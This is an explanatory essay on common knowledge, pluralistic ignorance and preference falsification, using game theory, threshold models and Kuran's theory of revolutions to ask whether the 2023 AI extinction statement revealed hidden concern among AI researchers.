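# Common knowledge, preference falsification and how expert statements break a silence

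## What is common knowledge, and why did the 2023 AI statement aim to create it?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement for short, on 30 May 2023. Its signers declared in a single 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

Kevin Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement had more than 350 signers on the day of release. The first two are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Next come the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's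 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also highlights the writers of the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders.

The organisers wrote in a short preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. They also wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take those risks seriously. Neither aim is persuasion in the ordinary sense. The statement contains no argument that extinction is likely, so a reader who thought the idea absurd on 29 May would have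 found only the signatories' names as a reason to reconsider.

The plan therefore makes sense only if many people were already worried but kept it to themselves. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, believed this was the case. He described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He called it "a very common misconception, even in the A.I. community," that there were only a handful of "doomers". Hendrycks was promoting the statement at the time, and he gave no figures. Researchers can separately check the two claims in his remarks, that many experts were privately worried and that their colleagues underestimated how many.

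### Four terms

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him he would be late again. The fact is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

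The other two terms concern opinions. Suppose that eight of the ten researchers in a laboratory worry about extinction from AI, and that each of the eight supposes she has at most one colleague on her side. This is pluralistic ignorance: most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. Suppose further that one of the eight, when the subject comes up at lunch, shrugs and calls it science fiction, because she expects her colleagues to think less of her if she does not. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification. Her private preference, the view she would express if there were no social pressure, differs from the public preference that she expresses to others, and the pressure is the reason. (Kuran also built a model of how such a silence can last for years and then break quickly.)

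Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification tend to reinforce each other, since people who hide their views make it harder for others to tell how common those views are. But preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance. Employees who all think a project is hopeless may know that their colleagues agree and still praise it in front of the manager.

The students in the classroom all knew about the late instructor beforehand, but the researchers in the laboratory wrongly believe that most of their colleagues are not worried. This difference matters for judging the extinction statement. In the laboratory, a public announcement would correct each researcher's estimate of how many colleagues are worried, and would also let each of them know that the others' estimates had changed. An anonymous survey, with the result mailed to each person separately, could correct the estimates,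 but only something public could make the result common knowledge, which the organisers said they wanted.

### "Everyone knows", repeated without end

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), a textbook on the logic of knowledge, uses traffic lights to show why the higher layers matter. Even if every driver knows that red means stop and green means go, a driver approaching a green light has no reason to feel safe unless she knows that the drivers on the crossing road also know the rule and follow it. The philosopher David Lewis studied conventions of this kind in *Convention* (1969), the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge.

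Lewis had to deal with an obvious difficulty, which is that nobody can think infinitely many thoughts. His solution, as Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reconstructs it, was to look for some public state of affairs that supplies the whole series at a stroke. Call this state of affairs A and the fact in question *p*. Then *p* is common knowledge in a population if A holds and meets three conditions:

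1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone that *p*.

Suppose newspapers print the list of signatories on their front pages. Ann sees it, so she has reason to believe that these people signed. She also has reason to believe that Bob has seen the list. If she can assume that Bob draws the same conclusions from a newspaper as she does, she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe they signed. Bob can make the same assumption about her, and she can work that out, which adds the next layer. Lewis required only that these reasons be available to Ann, so she doesn't have to work through each layer.

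Lewis's account depends heavily on the assumption that Ann and Bob reason alike. He wrote of shared "inductive standards and background information", but Vromen points out that he did not formally prove the step that depends on them. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden later filled the gap with two explicit axioms. In practice, the assumption can be false. If Ann sees a chief executive's signature as a confession and Bob sees it as publicity, they have common knowledge of the signature but of little else.

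The game theorist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge mathematically. His definition starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each person's information divides this set into cells, and she can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within a cell apart. She knows an event if it happens in every state of her cell. The event is common knowledge if it happens in every state that can be reached from the true state by a chain of steps. The first step goes to any state that person 1 cannot rule out, the second goes from there to any state that person 2 could not rule out if that were the true one, and the steps continue to alternate between them.

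Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about two people who start from the same prior probabilities. If their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. It is not enough for each to know the other's estimate, as he showed with a small example. Four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, are equally likely, and the true one is *a*. Person 1 can distinguish {*a*, *b*} from {*c*, *d*}. Person 2 can distinguish {*a*, *b*, *c*} from {*d*}. The event happens in *a* and *d*.

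Person 1 gives the event a probability of 1/2, and person 2 gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But person 2 cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* person 1 could not rule out *d*, where person 2 would be certain of the event. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows her estimate, which is enough to let them go on disagreeing.

The theorem does not apply directly to the extinction statement, because the signers published no probabilities. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities, and he allowed that this might count against the assumption of equal priors. His test for common knowledge does apply to the statement, and a well-known puzzle shows how it works.

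### Three children, two of them muddy

Three children have been playing outside. Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Charlie does not. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own, and none of them mentions what they see. Their father arrives and announces, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." Then he repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Each time, they all answer honestly and at the same moment.

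All three children already knew what the father told them, that at least one of them was muddy. Alice could see the mud on Bob, Bob could see the mud on Alice, and Charlie could see both. This made it mutual knowledge, but Fagin and colleagues prove that without the announcement, the children would keep answering "No" however many times the father repeated his question.

Before her father speaks, Alice sees one muddy face, Bob's, and for all she knows her own is clean. If it were, Bob would see two clean faces and would not know that anyone was muddy. So Alice knows that somebody is muddy, but not that Bob knows it. She cannot rule out that only Bob is muddy, and in that case Bob could not rule out that nobody is. These two moves form a path of the kind that Aumann's test checks for, from the true state to one in which all three children are clean.

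The father's words rule out that possibility, because every child hears them and sees the others hearing them. When he asks his question the first time, all three children say "No". Alice sees mud on Bob, Bob sees mud on Alice, and Charlie sees mud on both of them.

Alice can now reason that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen two clean faces and, knowing that at least one child was muddy, answered "Yes". He answered "No", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way from Alice's answer, and both say "Yes" to the second question. Charlie says "No" again because he cannot yet tell whether he is a third muddy child. Once he hears the other two, he knows he is clean, because if all three were muddy, Alice and Bob could not have been sure so early.

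| Moment | Arrangements of mud that remain possible on the public evidence | Alice (muddy) | Bob (muddy) | Charlie (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 8 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| First question after the announcement | 7 ("all clean" has dropped out) | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Second question | 4 (the three cases with one muddy child have dropped out) | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |
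| After the second answers | 1 | Knows she is muddy | Knows he is muddy | Knows he is clean |

In the first round, three children say that they do not know, and two of them learn something from these answers. Before the announcement, Alice would have learned nothing from a "No" from Bob, because he would have said it whether or not she was muddy. Now he would say it only if she was muddy.

If *k* children are muddy, then before the father speaks, "everyone knows that everyone knows... that at least one child is muddy" is true to a depth of *k* − 1 but false at depth *k*. After he speaks, the muddy children answer "Yes" at the *k*th question.

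Fagin and colleagues then vary how the father delivers his news. If he tells each child privately, the news has no effect, because none of them knows that the others have heard it. Now suppose each child has secretly hidden microphones on the others. Every child then knows that all the others have heard the father, but there is still no common knowledge, because none of them knows who else was listening in. Something similar must be common in professional life, where people learn second-hand what their colleagues think but can't be sure their colleagues know they have learned it.

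The puzzle is a limited model of worried scientists. It assumes that the children reason perfectly and answer truthfully, and that this is common knowledge among them. If Alice suspects that Bob sometimes lies, she can no longer infer anything from his "No". More importantly, a child in the puzzle faces no penalty for speaking. Alice stays silent because she cannot work out the answer, whereas a researcher who falsifies her preferences knows what she thinks but fears the reaction. The puzzle shows that announcing what everybody already knows can change what people are able to infer, but whether it also changes what frightened people are willing to say is an empirical question.

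### How exact does it have to be?

If one doubt anywhere along an endless chain can undo strict common knowledge, a newspaper story that some readers may have missed seems unlikely to produce it. The economist Rubinstein (1989) made this worry precise in *The Electronic Mail Game*.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want to have dinner where their favourite chef is cooking. He works at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi finds out which. Each friend gains 2 if they meet at the right branch and nothing if they meet at the wrong one. A friend who goes to A alone also gains nothing, but one who goes to B alone loses 4. Lizzi emails Joanna if the chef is at B, but not if he is at A. Joanna's computer automatically confirms the email, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until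 a message gets lost. Each message has the same small probability, ε, of getting lost.

If Joanna has received no email, the chef is probably at A, so she goes to A. Suppose Lizzi knows that the chef is at B but has had no confirmation of her email. Either the email failed, which had probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna will be at A. If Lizzi goes to B, she has a better-than-even chance of losing 4 and a less-than-even chance of gaining 2, so she would lose more than 1 on average. She therefore goes to A, although she knows the chef is not there. The same reasoning applies to Joanna when she has one email and no reply to her confirmation, then to Lizzi when she has one confirmation, and so on. After any finite number of messages, both friends go to A, as if they had never written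 to each other.

Hardly anyone believes real people would behave like this after seventeen confirmations, and Rubinstein noted the clash with intuition. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, attributes this clash to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's perfect rationality. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to go to B regardless, a few messages are enough.

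Lederman has also argued that people never attain common knowledge of anything. In his example, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. For all Alice can tell, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Bob; if it does, then for all he can tell, it looks 298 to her; and so on, until they lack common knowledge that it is taller than 100 centimetres. Daniel Immerman replied that this chain of reasoning stops wherever people know that some of the values in between cannot occur. Lederman meant his argument to cover public information of every kind, but it seems less of a threat to common knowledge of a list of signatures than of a mast's height, because Hinton's name is either on the list or not, with no intermediate cases.

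A more practical approach is to require something weaker than common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". An event is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with at least that probability, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone else does too, and so on without end. Setting *p* at 0.9 allows some doubt at every level, but the levels continue forever. Rubinstein's players are certain at many levels, but their knowledge stops after a finite number of them.

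Without the automatic replies, Lizzi sends a single email and hears nothing back. If Joanna intends to go to B whenever the email arrives, then going to B is worth 2(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 2 − 6ε, to Lizzi. This is above zero as long as ε is below one third; if one email in twenty is lost, it is 1.7. As Monderer and Samet showed, the friends can now coordinate on the better dinner, even though they know less about each other's knowledge than they did with the confirmations.

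A mediator who informs both friends in the same way also helps them coordinate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* shows that they can then choose the riskier, more rewarding course even if the state of the world is at most mutual knowledge, as long as messages rarely fail. A newspaper is more like that mediator than like a chain of private emails.

A small departure from common knowledge also allows only a small disagreement. Monderer and Samet found that, under common *p*-belief, two people with the same priors may disagree, but their estimates can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) lowered this limit to 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.95, the estimates can therefore differ by at most five percentage points, and at *p* = 1 they must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

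How high *p* must be depends on the stakes. In the dinner game, if the penalty for being alone at B rises from 4 to 98, Lizzi will risk the trip only if fewer than one email in fifty gets lost. The same should hold for speaking up. An engineer who mentions a fear of extinction in front of the people who decide on his promotion may want to be much surer that others will speak up too than a tenured professor, who risks little more than embarrassment.

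### Why people must see that others have seen

Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied this theory to public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that ceremonies, rallies and televised events matter partly because each person in the audience knows that the others are watching. On this account, a mass broadcast has more effect than the same message sent to each person in a private letter.

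Chwe's earlier model of revolt illustrates the point clearly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Four people each have a threshold of three, meaning that each would join a revolt if at least three people, themselves included, took part. People learn one another's thresholds only from those they talk to. The example compares two arrangements, each with four links. In the first, the four form a square, and each talks to two neighbours but not to the person opposite. In the second, which Chwe calls a kite, three of them all talk to each other, and the fourth talks to only one of the three.

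In the square, nobody revolts. Person 1 knows that she and her two neighbours, persons 2 and 4, are willing to revolt, and that three people are enough. But persons 2 and 4 do not know each other's thresholds, so as far as person 2 knows, person 4 would never revolt. Person 1 knows this about person 2, and does not know the threshold of person 3, who is opposite her, so she cannot count on person 2 to act. All four are in the same position, so they all stay at home even though each of them knows that enough people are willing.

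In the kite, the three who talk to each other do revolt, because each of them knows that the other two are willing and that the other two know it. Both networks have the same number of willing people and links, so the outcomes differ because of who can observe whose conversations.

Before 30 May 2023, the extinction statement circulated privately. According to Roose, the organisers first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Someone who saw the text at that stage might have learned that a few colleagues agreed with it. Publication put all the names and job titles on a single page that anyone could open, and the news agencies and large newspapers reported it the same day. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, adds that the release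 coincided with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden at which AI regulation was on the agenda.

Common knowledge belongs to a particular group, and the publicity will have worked better for some groups than for others. In June 2023, an AI researcher could assume that her colleagues had heard about the statement, while a member of a national parliament could be less sure that other members had.

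### What a signature makes known

Lewis came to regret choosing the term "common knowledge." Vromen quotes him later admitting that what a group holds in common in this way need not be knowledge and may even be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* make the same point with a version of the muddy-children puzzle in which a cook makes the announcement. If the cook is not telling the truth, the listeners end up with a common belief but no knowledge.

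The extinction statement made it common knowledge, or nearly so, that these people had signed this sentence. The organisers had checked the signatures, and no signer could easily deny having signed. The signatures are some evidence that extinction from AI is a serious danger, as expert opinion usually is, but they do not prove it. Someone can accept that everyone on the list signed and still think they are mistaken.

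The list of signatures also doesn't show how strongly the signers believe the statement. DW noted the day the statement was released that it left out what the risks were, how severe the signers thought them, how to reduce them and who should do it. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign in good conscience, as could one who puts it at one in two, because either figure would justify making the problem a global priority. The signers' motives are just as hard to determine, since several ran companies that were racing to build the technology while asking governments to regulate it. In Kuran's terms, a signature is a public preference, which people can falsify by signing as well as by keeping quiet.

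This gap may matter less than it seems to for a researcher deciding whether to speak. She fears what her colleagues will say to her, which depends more on what they are prepared to defend in public than on what they privately believe. If she raises the subject at work and a colleague calls it ridiculous, she can mention Hinton, Bengio and possibly her own chief executive, and the colleague knows that she can.

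## How does a common view stay hidden, and how does it come out?

A researcher who can point to Hinton's signature risks less by raising the subject of extinction than she did before. Kuran's theory is about that risk. He introduced the term preference falsification in a 1987 article, *Chameleon Voters and Public Choice*, applied the idea to revolutions two years later, and developed it in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). His best-known cases are dictatorships, where candour can lead to prison, but the theory applies wherever people care what others think of them and cannot tell what others privately believe.

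In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran said that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, it would be easy to see that they were about to topple a dynasty. In fact, each citizen knows only their own preference, which is the reverse of the muddy children puzzle, where each child can see every forehead except their own.

### What a person weighs before speaking

In Kuran's theory, three things matter to a person deciding what to say in public. She may care how her words affect the outcome. She cares about her reputation, because others will reward or punish her for the position she takes. And she gets some satisfaction from saying what she thinks, or feels some resentment and humiliation if she says the opposite.

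Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, omitted the effect on the outcome from his model. One citizen among millions has almost no influence on who governs, so she treats the result as given and decides on the other two grounds. His citizens carry different weights (a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region), but he assumed that even the largest weight is very small. That assumption is reasonable for most scientists, but less so for a Turing Award winner, who might sign a statement because he expects governments to take notice.

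The model places each person's private preference, *x*, on a scale from 0 (keep the present order) to 1 (replace it). *S* is the share of people whom she expects to side publicly with the opposition. Her two options are then worth:

- F(*S*) + N(*x*) if she sides with the opposition
- f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*) if she sides with the government

F and f are the reputational rewards from the two camps. Each reward grows with the size of its camp because the camp's members provide it. N is the satisfaction she gets from honesty, which increases as her words get closer to her private preference. Her threshold is the value of *S* at which the two options are equally good.

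Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each side of an argument gives its members ten points of approval multiplied by its share of the group. A worried researcher also gets six points more satisfaction from voicing her worry than from denying it. If *S* is the share of the group voicing the worry, speaking up is worth 10*S* + 6 to her and conforming is worth 10(1 − *S*). These are equal when *S* is 0.2, so she will speak once a fifth of the group does. If she got only two points from honesty, her threshold would be 40 per cent. A colleague who privately thinks the worry is silly might lose four points of satisfaction by voicing it, but even he will do so once 70 per cent of the group has.

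In an earlier theory of revolution by the economist Gordon Tullock, honesty has no value, so people change sides as soon as doing so is better for their reputation. Kuran thought events in Iran counted against this. The supporters of the Shah, Iran's monarch until 1979, did not all desert him at once, and some stayed loyal at great risk to themselves even after he fell.

Thresholds also depend on people's circumstances, not only their private preferences. Two researchers may be equally worried, but one has tenure and the other has a mortgage and a fixed-term contract. If the second stays silent for longer, that doesn't mean she is less worried.

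Kuran simplified the choice by assuming that political parties deal harshly with freethinkers and that staying neutral is never worthwhile, so his citizens always take one side or the other. In a university or a company, people can often stay neutral with little penalty. A specialist in image recognition can go for years without telling anyone what she thinks about extinction. Kuran would call this self-censorship, which is passive, whereas preference falsification means acting out a preference that one does not have. But colleagues who never hear her mention the subject will probably assume that it does not trouble her, so this milder silence can also hide a common view.

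### Two groups that look the same

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already shown how much can depend on the distribution of thresholds. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join first. "Instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone. He assigned a threshold of 100 per cent to people who would never join.

Kuran combined this idea with hidden preferences. Take two groups of ten people with the following thresholds, in per cent:

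| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Group B | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In both groups, person 1 speaks and nobody follows, because one speaker is 10 per cent of the group and the next person needs 20 per cent to have spoken before joining in. A visitor to either group would think that one person was eccentric and the other nine were content. The only difference between the groups is that person 3 is slightly more cautious in group B.

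Now suppose that something small, such as an argument with her manager, lowers person 2's threshold to 10 per cent in both groups. In group A she joins person 1, so 20 per cent are speaking. That is enough for person 3, who brings in person 4, and so on until nine of the ten are speaking and only person 10 is silent. In group B, person 2 also speaks, but person 3 needs 30 per cent and sees only 20, so the process stops with two speakers.

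The average threshold is now 46 per cent in group A and 47 per cent in group B, yet 90 per cent of people speak in group A and 20 per cent in group B. It also matters whose threshold falls. If person 7 in the original group A had come down from 60 to 20 per cent, a much larger change, nobody would have noticed, because only one person would have been speaking and person 7 would still have been waiting for a second. Group B is closer to speaking out than it looks. If either of the two people with a threshold of 30 per cent came down to 20, 90 per cent would end up speaking there too.

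Under the made-up payoffs from earlier, a member of group A with a threshold below 50 per cent wants to express worry because it is her honest view, while a member with a threshold above 50 per cent would be going against her own view by doing so. Five members are therefore privately worried, one is indifferent and four are not worried. Before the chain starts, 10 per cent express worry, which is 40 points below the true figure of 50 per cent. Afterwards 90 per cent do, which is 40 points above it.

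Kuran argued in *Private and Public Preferences* that joining a riot shows that a person would rather riot than not, but does not show that she wants a change of government. He used this to explain why revolutionary governments often turn on their own supporters. Many who marched through Iran's cities shouting "Death to the Shah" had done well under him, and the new rulers had good reason to suspect that some would change sides again.

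Larger groups can be just as sensitive to small differences in thresholds. De Marzo, in lecture slides on Granovetter's model, considers a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 per cent. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the process stops at about four people. If it is 13, almost everyone joins, because the wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, which keeps the process going. De Marzo warns that it is risky to infer people's preferences from what a crowd ends up doing.

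### Why insiders are surprised too

If so much depends on small differences that nobody can observe, even well-informed people should fail to foresee an upheaval. Kuran collected evidence of such failures. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. In December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Early in 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin said in Switzerland that he expected his generation to die before the revolution came.

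Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their governments looked invincible, which gave each citizen another reason to keep quiet.

A silence can become less stable because more people privately want change, because the penalties for speaking fall, or because people revise their estimate of how many others would speak. In Kuran's model, a shift in private preferences can make open opposition more likely but cannot start it by itself. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as the scale allows, yet everyone still supports the government in public because nobody gains by being the first to oppose it.

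A published list of names most directly affects people's estimates of how many others would speak. Its effect depends on the hidden distribution, as three of Kuran's cases show. In all three, nobody publicly opposes the government.

- In one society, opposition dies away however large people believe it to be.
- In another, it dies away if people expect it to be below 50 per cent, but grows to 80 per cent if they expect it to be higher.
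- In a third, the tipping point is 20 per cent, and beyond it the whole population joins.

Kuran measured a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. The three societies score 0, 0.3 and 0.8. An announcement that convinced people in each society that 30 per cent of them oppose the government would have no lasting effect in the first two, but would bring down the government in the third. So even if people stay silent after an expert statement, many of them may have been worried.

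Lower penalties for speaking out can also start the process. Kuran noted that the Shah had given the press more freedom shortly before the uprising, partly to pre-empt American pressure over human rights. When people can criticise a government more safely, hatred of it becomes easier to see, which encourages others to speak. The extinction statement may have worked similarly inside some companies. An employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind who saw her chief executive's name on the list learned that one more person was worried and that the person with the most power over her career was unlikely to punish her for agreeing.

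Kuran thought that the job of revolutionary leaders was to expose hidden discontent, and that they could do it without knowing exactly how much there was. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the Shah would soon fall, though he privately doubted that the movement would win. Hendrycks was in a similar position when he called the statement a "coming-out", because he could sense that people were hiding their concern but could not count them.

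### Hiding a view means hiding the reasons for it

Suppose a colleague asks the researcher who called extinction "science fiction" at lunch to give her reasons. She might say that engineers could always switch off a dangerous system, although she has read objections to this that she finds convincing. Mentioning them would reveal her real opinion. Kuran called this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting what one knows because of social pressure. It usually accompanies preference falsification, since a feigned opinion is hard to believe without supporting reasons. Someone who pretends to favour import quotas, for example, has to produce facts and arguments for them.

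Preference falsification by experts is particularly harmful because other people rely on them for reasons as well as conclusions. A doctoral student who overhears a senior researcher call the off switch a sufficient answer concludes that she believes it, and he may sincerely repeat it to his own students. He never hears the objections she kept to herself and has no way of knowing that anything is missing.

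Kuran thought that a feigned consensus could become a real one. Older people who dislike an institution keep their criticisms to themselves, and the young grow up without hearing them. Eventually most people support the institution because they cannot think of a good argument against it. A public statement then has no hidden majority to reveal, and anyone who wants to change minds has to persuade people from the beginning.

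Someone convinced that AI could cause extinction can misuse this argument to dismiss any survey in which experts say they are not worried, by claiming that earlier silence kept the good arguments from them. That claim is credible only with evidence that researchers once knew the arguments and stopped passing them on. The experts may instead have heard the arguments and found them weak.

Democracies partly correct for hidden preferences with the secret ballot, which lets voters learn that they are in the majority without anyone having to speak first. Scientists do not vote on the dangers of their field, and the nearest equivalent, an anonymous survey, usually collects their conclusions but not their reasons. A signed statement has the same limitation. Colleagues learn where an expert stands when she signs, but the arguments she has avoided in conversation with them become public only if she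 goes on to make them.

### Why many people may start speaking at once

A sudden rise in the number of people expressing a view does not prove they had been hiding it, because they may have changed their minds. In Kuran's model of a reputational cascade, private views stay the same, but each person who speaks makes it less socially risky for the next person to do so.

In an informational cascade, people change their private views because they treat what others say or do as evidence. A researcher who has never studied the risks may start to worry because Hinton and Bengio are worried and she thinks they know more about neural networks than she does. She wasn't hiding this worry before they spoke. If enough people reason like this, a view that many people express may rest on the independent judgement of a few.

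The political scientist Susanne Lohmann used this idea in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) to explain the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany. The protests grew to about 70,000 people on 9 October 1989 and to several hundred thousand by early November. In her account, each East German had some experience of the government's failings but did not know how typical it was. People who marched at personal risk showed that their experience had been bad. Onlookers learned little from committed radicals, who would have marched anyway, and much more from the turnout of people with moderate views.

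Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, notes that Kuran and Lohmann both started from threshold models like Granovetter's and stressed how little people in an authoritarian state know about one another. In Kuran's model, a bystander learns from the crowd that it has become safer to say what she already thinks, while in Lohmann's she learns something about the government. People may also join because a large turnout makes them expect the cause to succeed, a mechanism that *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) lists alongside the wish to belong.

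Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another kind of chain in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge a danger as more likely if examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each news report therefore makes the danger seem more plausible, which makes the public want more reports. Social pressure adds to the effect, because anyone who doubts the danger begins to look callous. They argued, for example, that public alarm far exceeded what the evidence supported at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump.

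The simplest alternative explanation is a common shock, an event that changes many people's minds at the same time without any of them watching the others. For AI, the obvious candidates are OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A researcher who tried GPT-4 on her own problems, was alarmed by the answers and said so in June might have spoken up even if the extinction statement had never appeared.

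These explanations have different implications for what an observer should find:

| | Private belief | Public speech | Order in which people speak | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational cascade | Stays the same | Rises in steps as people see others speak | People with strong views or little to lose go first, and people with vulnerable careers go late | Sceptics become quieter in public but give the same answers in anonymous surveys |
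| Informational cascade | Moves towards the view of the early speakers | Rises as people learn what others think, especially those they consider well informed | People with evidence of their own go first, and people who know little about the subject follow | Falls in private as well as in public, except among people with strong contrary evidence |
| Availability cascade | Rises with the amount of discussion, whether or not there is new evidence | Follows news coverage and feeds it | Campaigners and journalists go first, then the wider public and officials | Becomes costly, because doubters seem not to care about victims |
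| Common shock | Changes soon after the event in everyone who learns of it | Rises soon after the event, even among people who have not heard from their colleagues | Depends on when people meet the new evidence, with no need for anyone to go first | Shrinks if the evidence is convincing, but costs no more than before |

Private belief is the most useful column, because a purely reputational cascade is the only one of the four that leaves it unchanged. To use it, a researcher needs anonymous answers from before and after the event, preferably from the same people. Without the earlier answers, the researcher can't tell someone who was already worried and has lost her fear of speaking from someone who has just become worried.

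Even then, the explanations can overlap. Soviet tanks had stopped earlier risings against communist rule in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956. In 1989, the Soviet Union did not intervene and most of the East European governments did not fire on the crowds, although the Chinese government had done so in Beijing that June. The news that tanks were unlikely to come reached everyone at about the same time and must have lowered most people's thresholds together. This common shock could also set off a reputational cascade among people who were still afraid and an informational cascade among people who were still unsure. The growth of the Leipzig crowds from week to week fits all three explanations.

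### Can anyone test a theory of hidden thresholds?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody observes a threshold. A defender of the theory can say that the thresholds must have been close together if a silence breaks, or that there must have been a gap if it lasts. These explanations are available only afterwards, and together they fit any outcome. The popularity of threshold models does not answer this objection. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that apply these or related models to subjects as different as revolutions, booing audiences, crime sprees and failed share offerings.

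In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) accepted that his theory could not predict when a revolution would happen, and he treated this as a prediction in itself. He argued that revolutions will continue to surprise the world as long as people falsify their preferences. A theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their timing, would refute him.

This shows that the theory makes a testable prediction, but the test is weak. Revolutions would also be hard to predict if they depended on whether one general obeyed an order or one ruler lost his nerve, even if nobody hid their views. Continued surprises are therefore little evidence for preference falsification in particular. To support it, researchers need to show that people's private and public preferences differed before the silence broke.

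People's memories are weak evidence that a view was once hidden. Kuran noted that after a revolution, people have an incentive to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order and how much they risked. Sunstein writes in his newsletter that people have recently told him they never liked diversity programmes but could not say so until now. Some of them no doubt mean it, but others may be adjusting to a new pressure and would say the same thing. Some of Kuran's own evidence has this problem, because he relied on accounts given after the revolution to claim that many Iranians had privately resented joining the Shah's political party. Most politically significant people had rushed to join it four years before the revolution. The same caution applies to an AI researcher who says in 2024 that she had been worried since 2015.

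A list experiment can detect views that people are still hiding. Suppose a survey team randomly splits 1,000 researchers into two halves. Those in the first half read four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Those in the second half do the same with a list that adds a fifth statement, that AI could cause human extinction. If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, the difference implies that about 40 per cent agree with the fifth statement, although the team cannot tell who they are. If only 25 per cent agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 15 per cent seem to be hiding their view.

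This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the estimate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points. A gap of 15 points would be barely large enough to detect, and few AI companies have enough researchers for a survey of this size. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since her answer reveals her view. And it measures how many people privately hold a view, but not how many others each of them is waiting for, so in the example of the ten colleagues, even a perfect list experiment would give the same number of worried people for both groups.

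*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test Kuran's explanation of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. The researchers had to make his theory more precise and elaborate to simulate it. Such simulations can show which assumptions make a cascade likely, but not whether real people behave as the program assumes.

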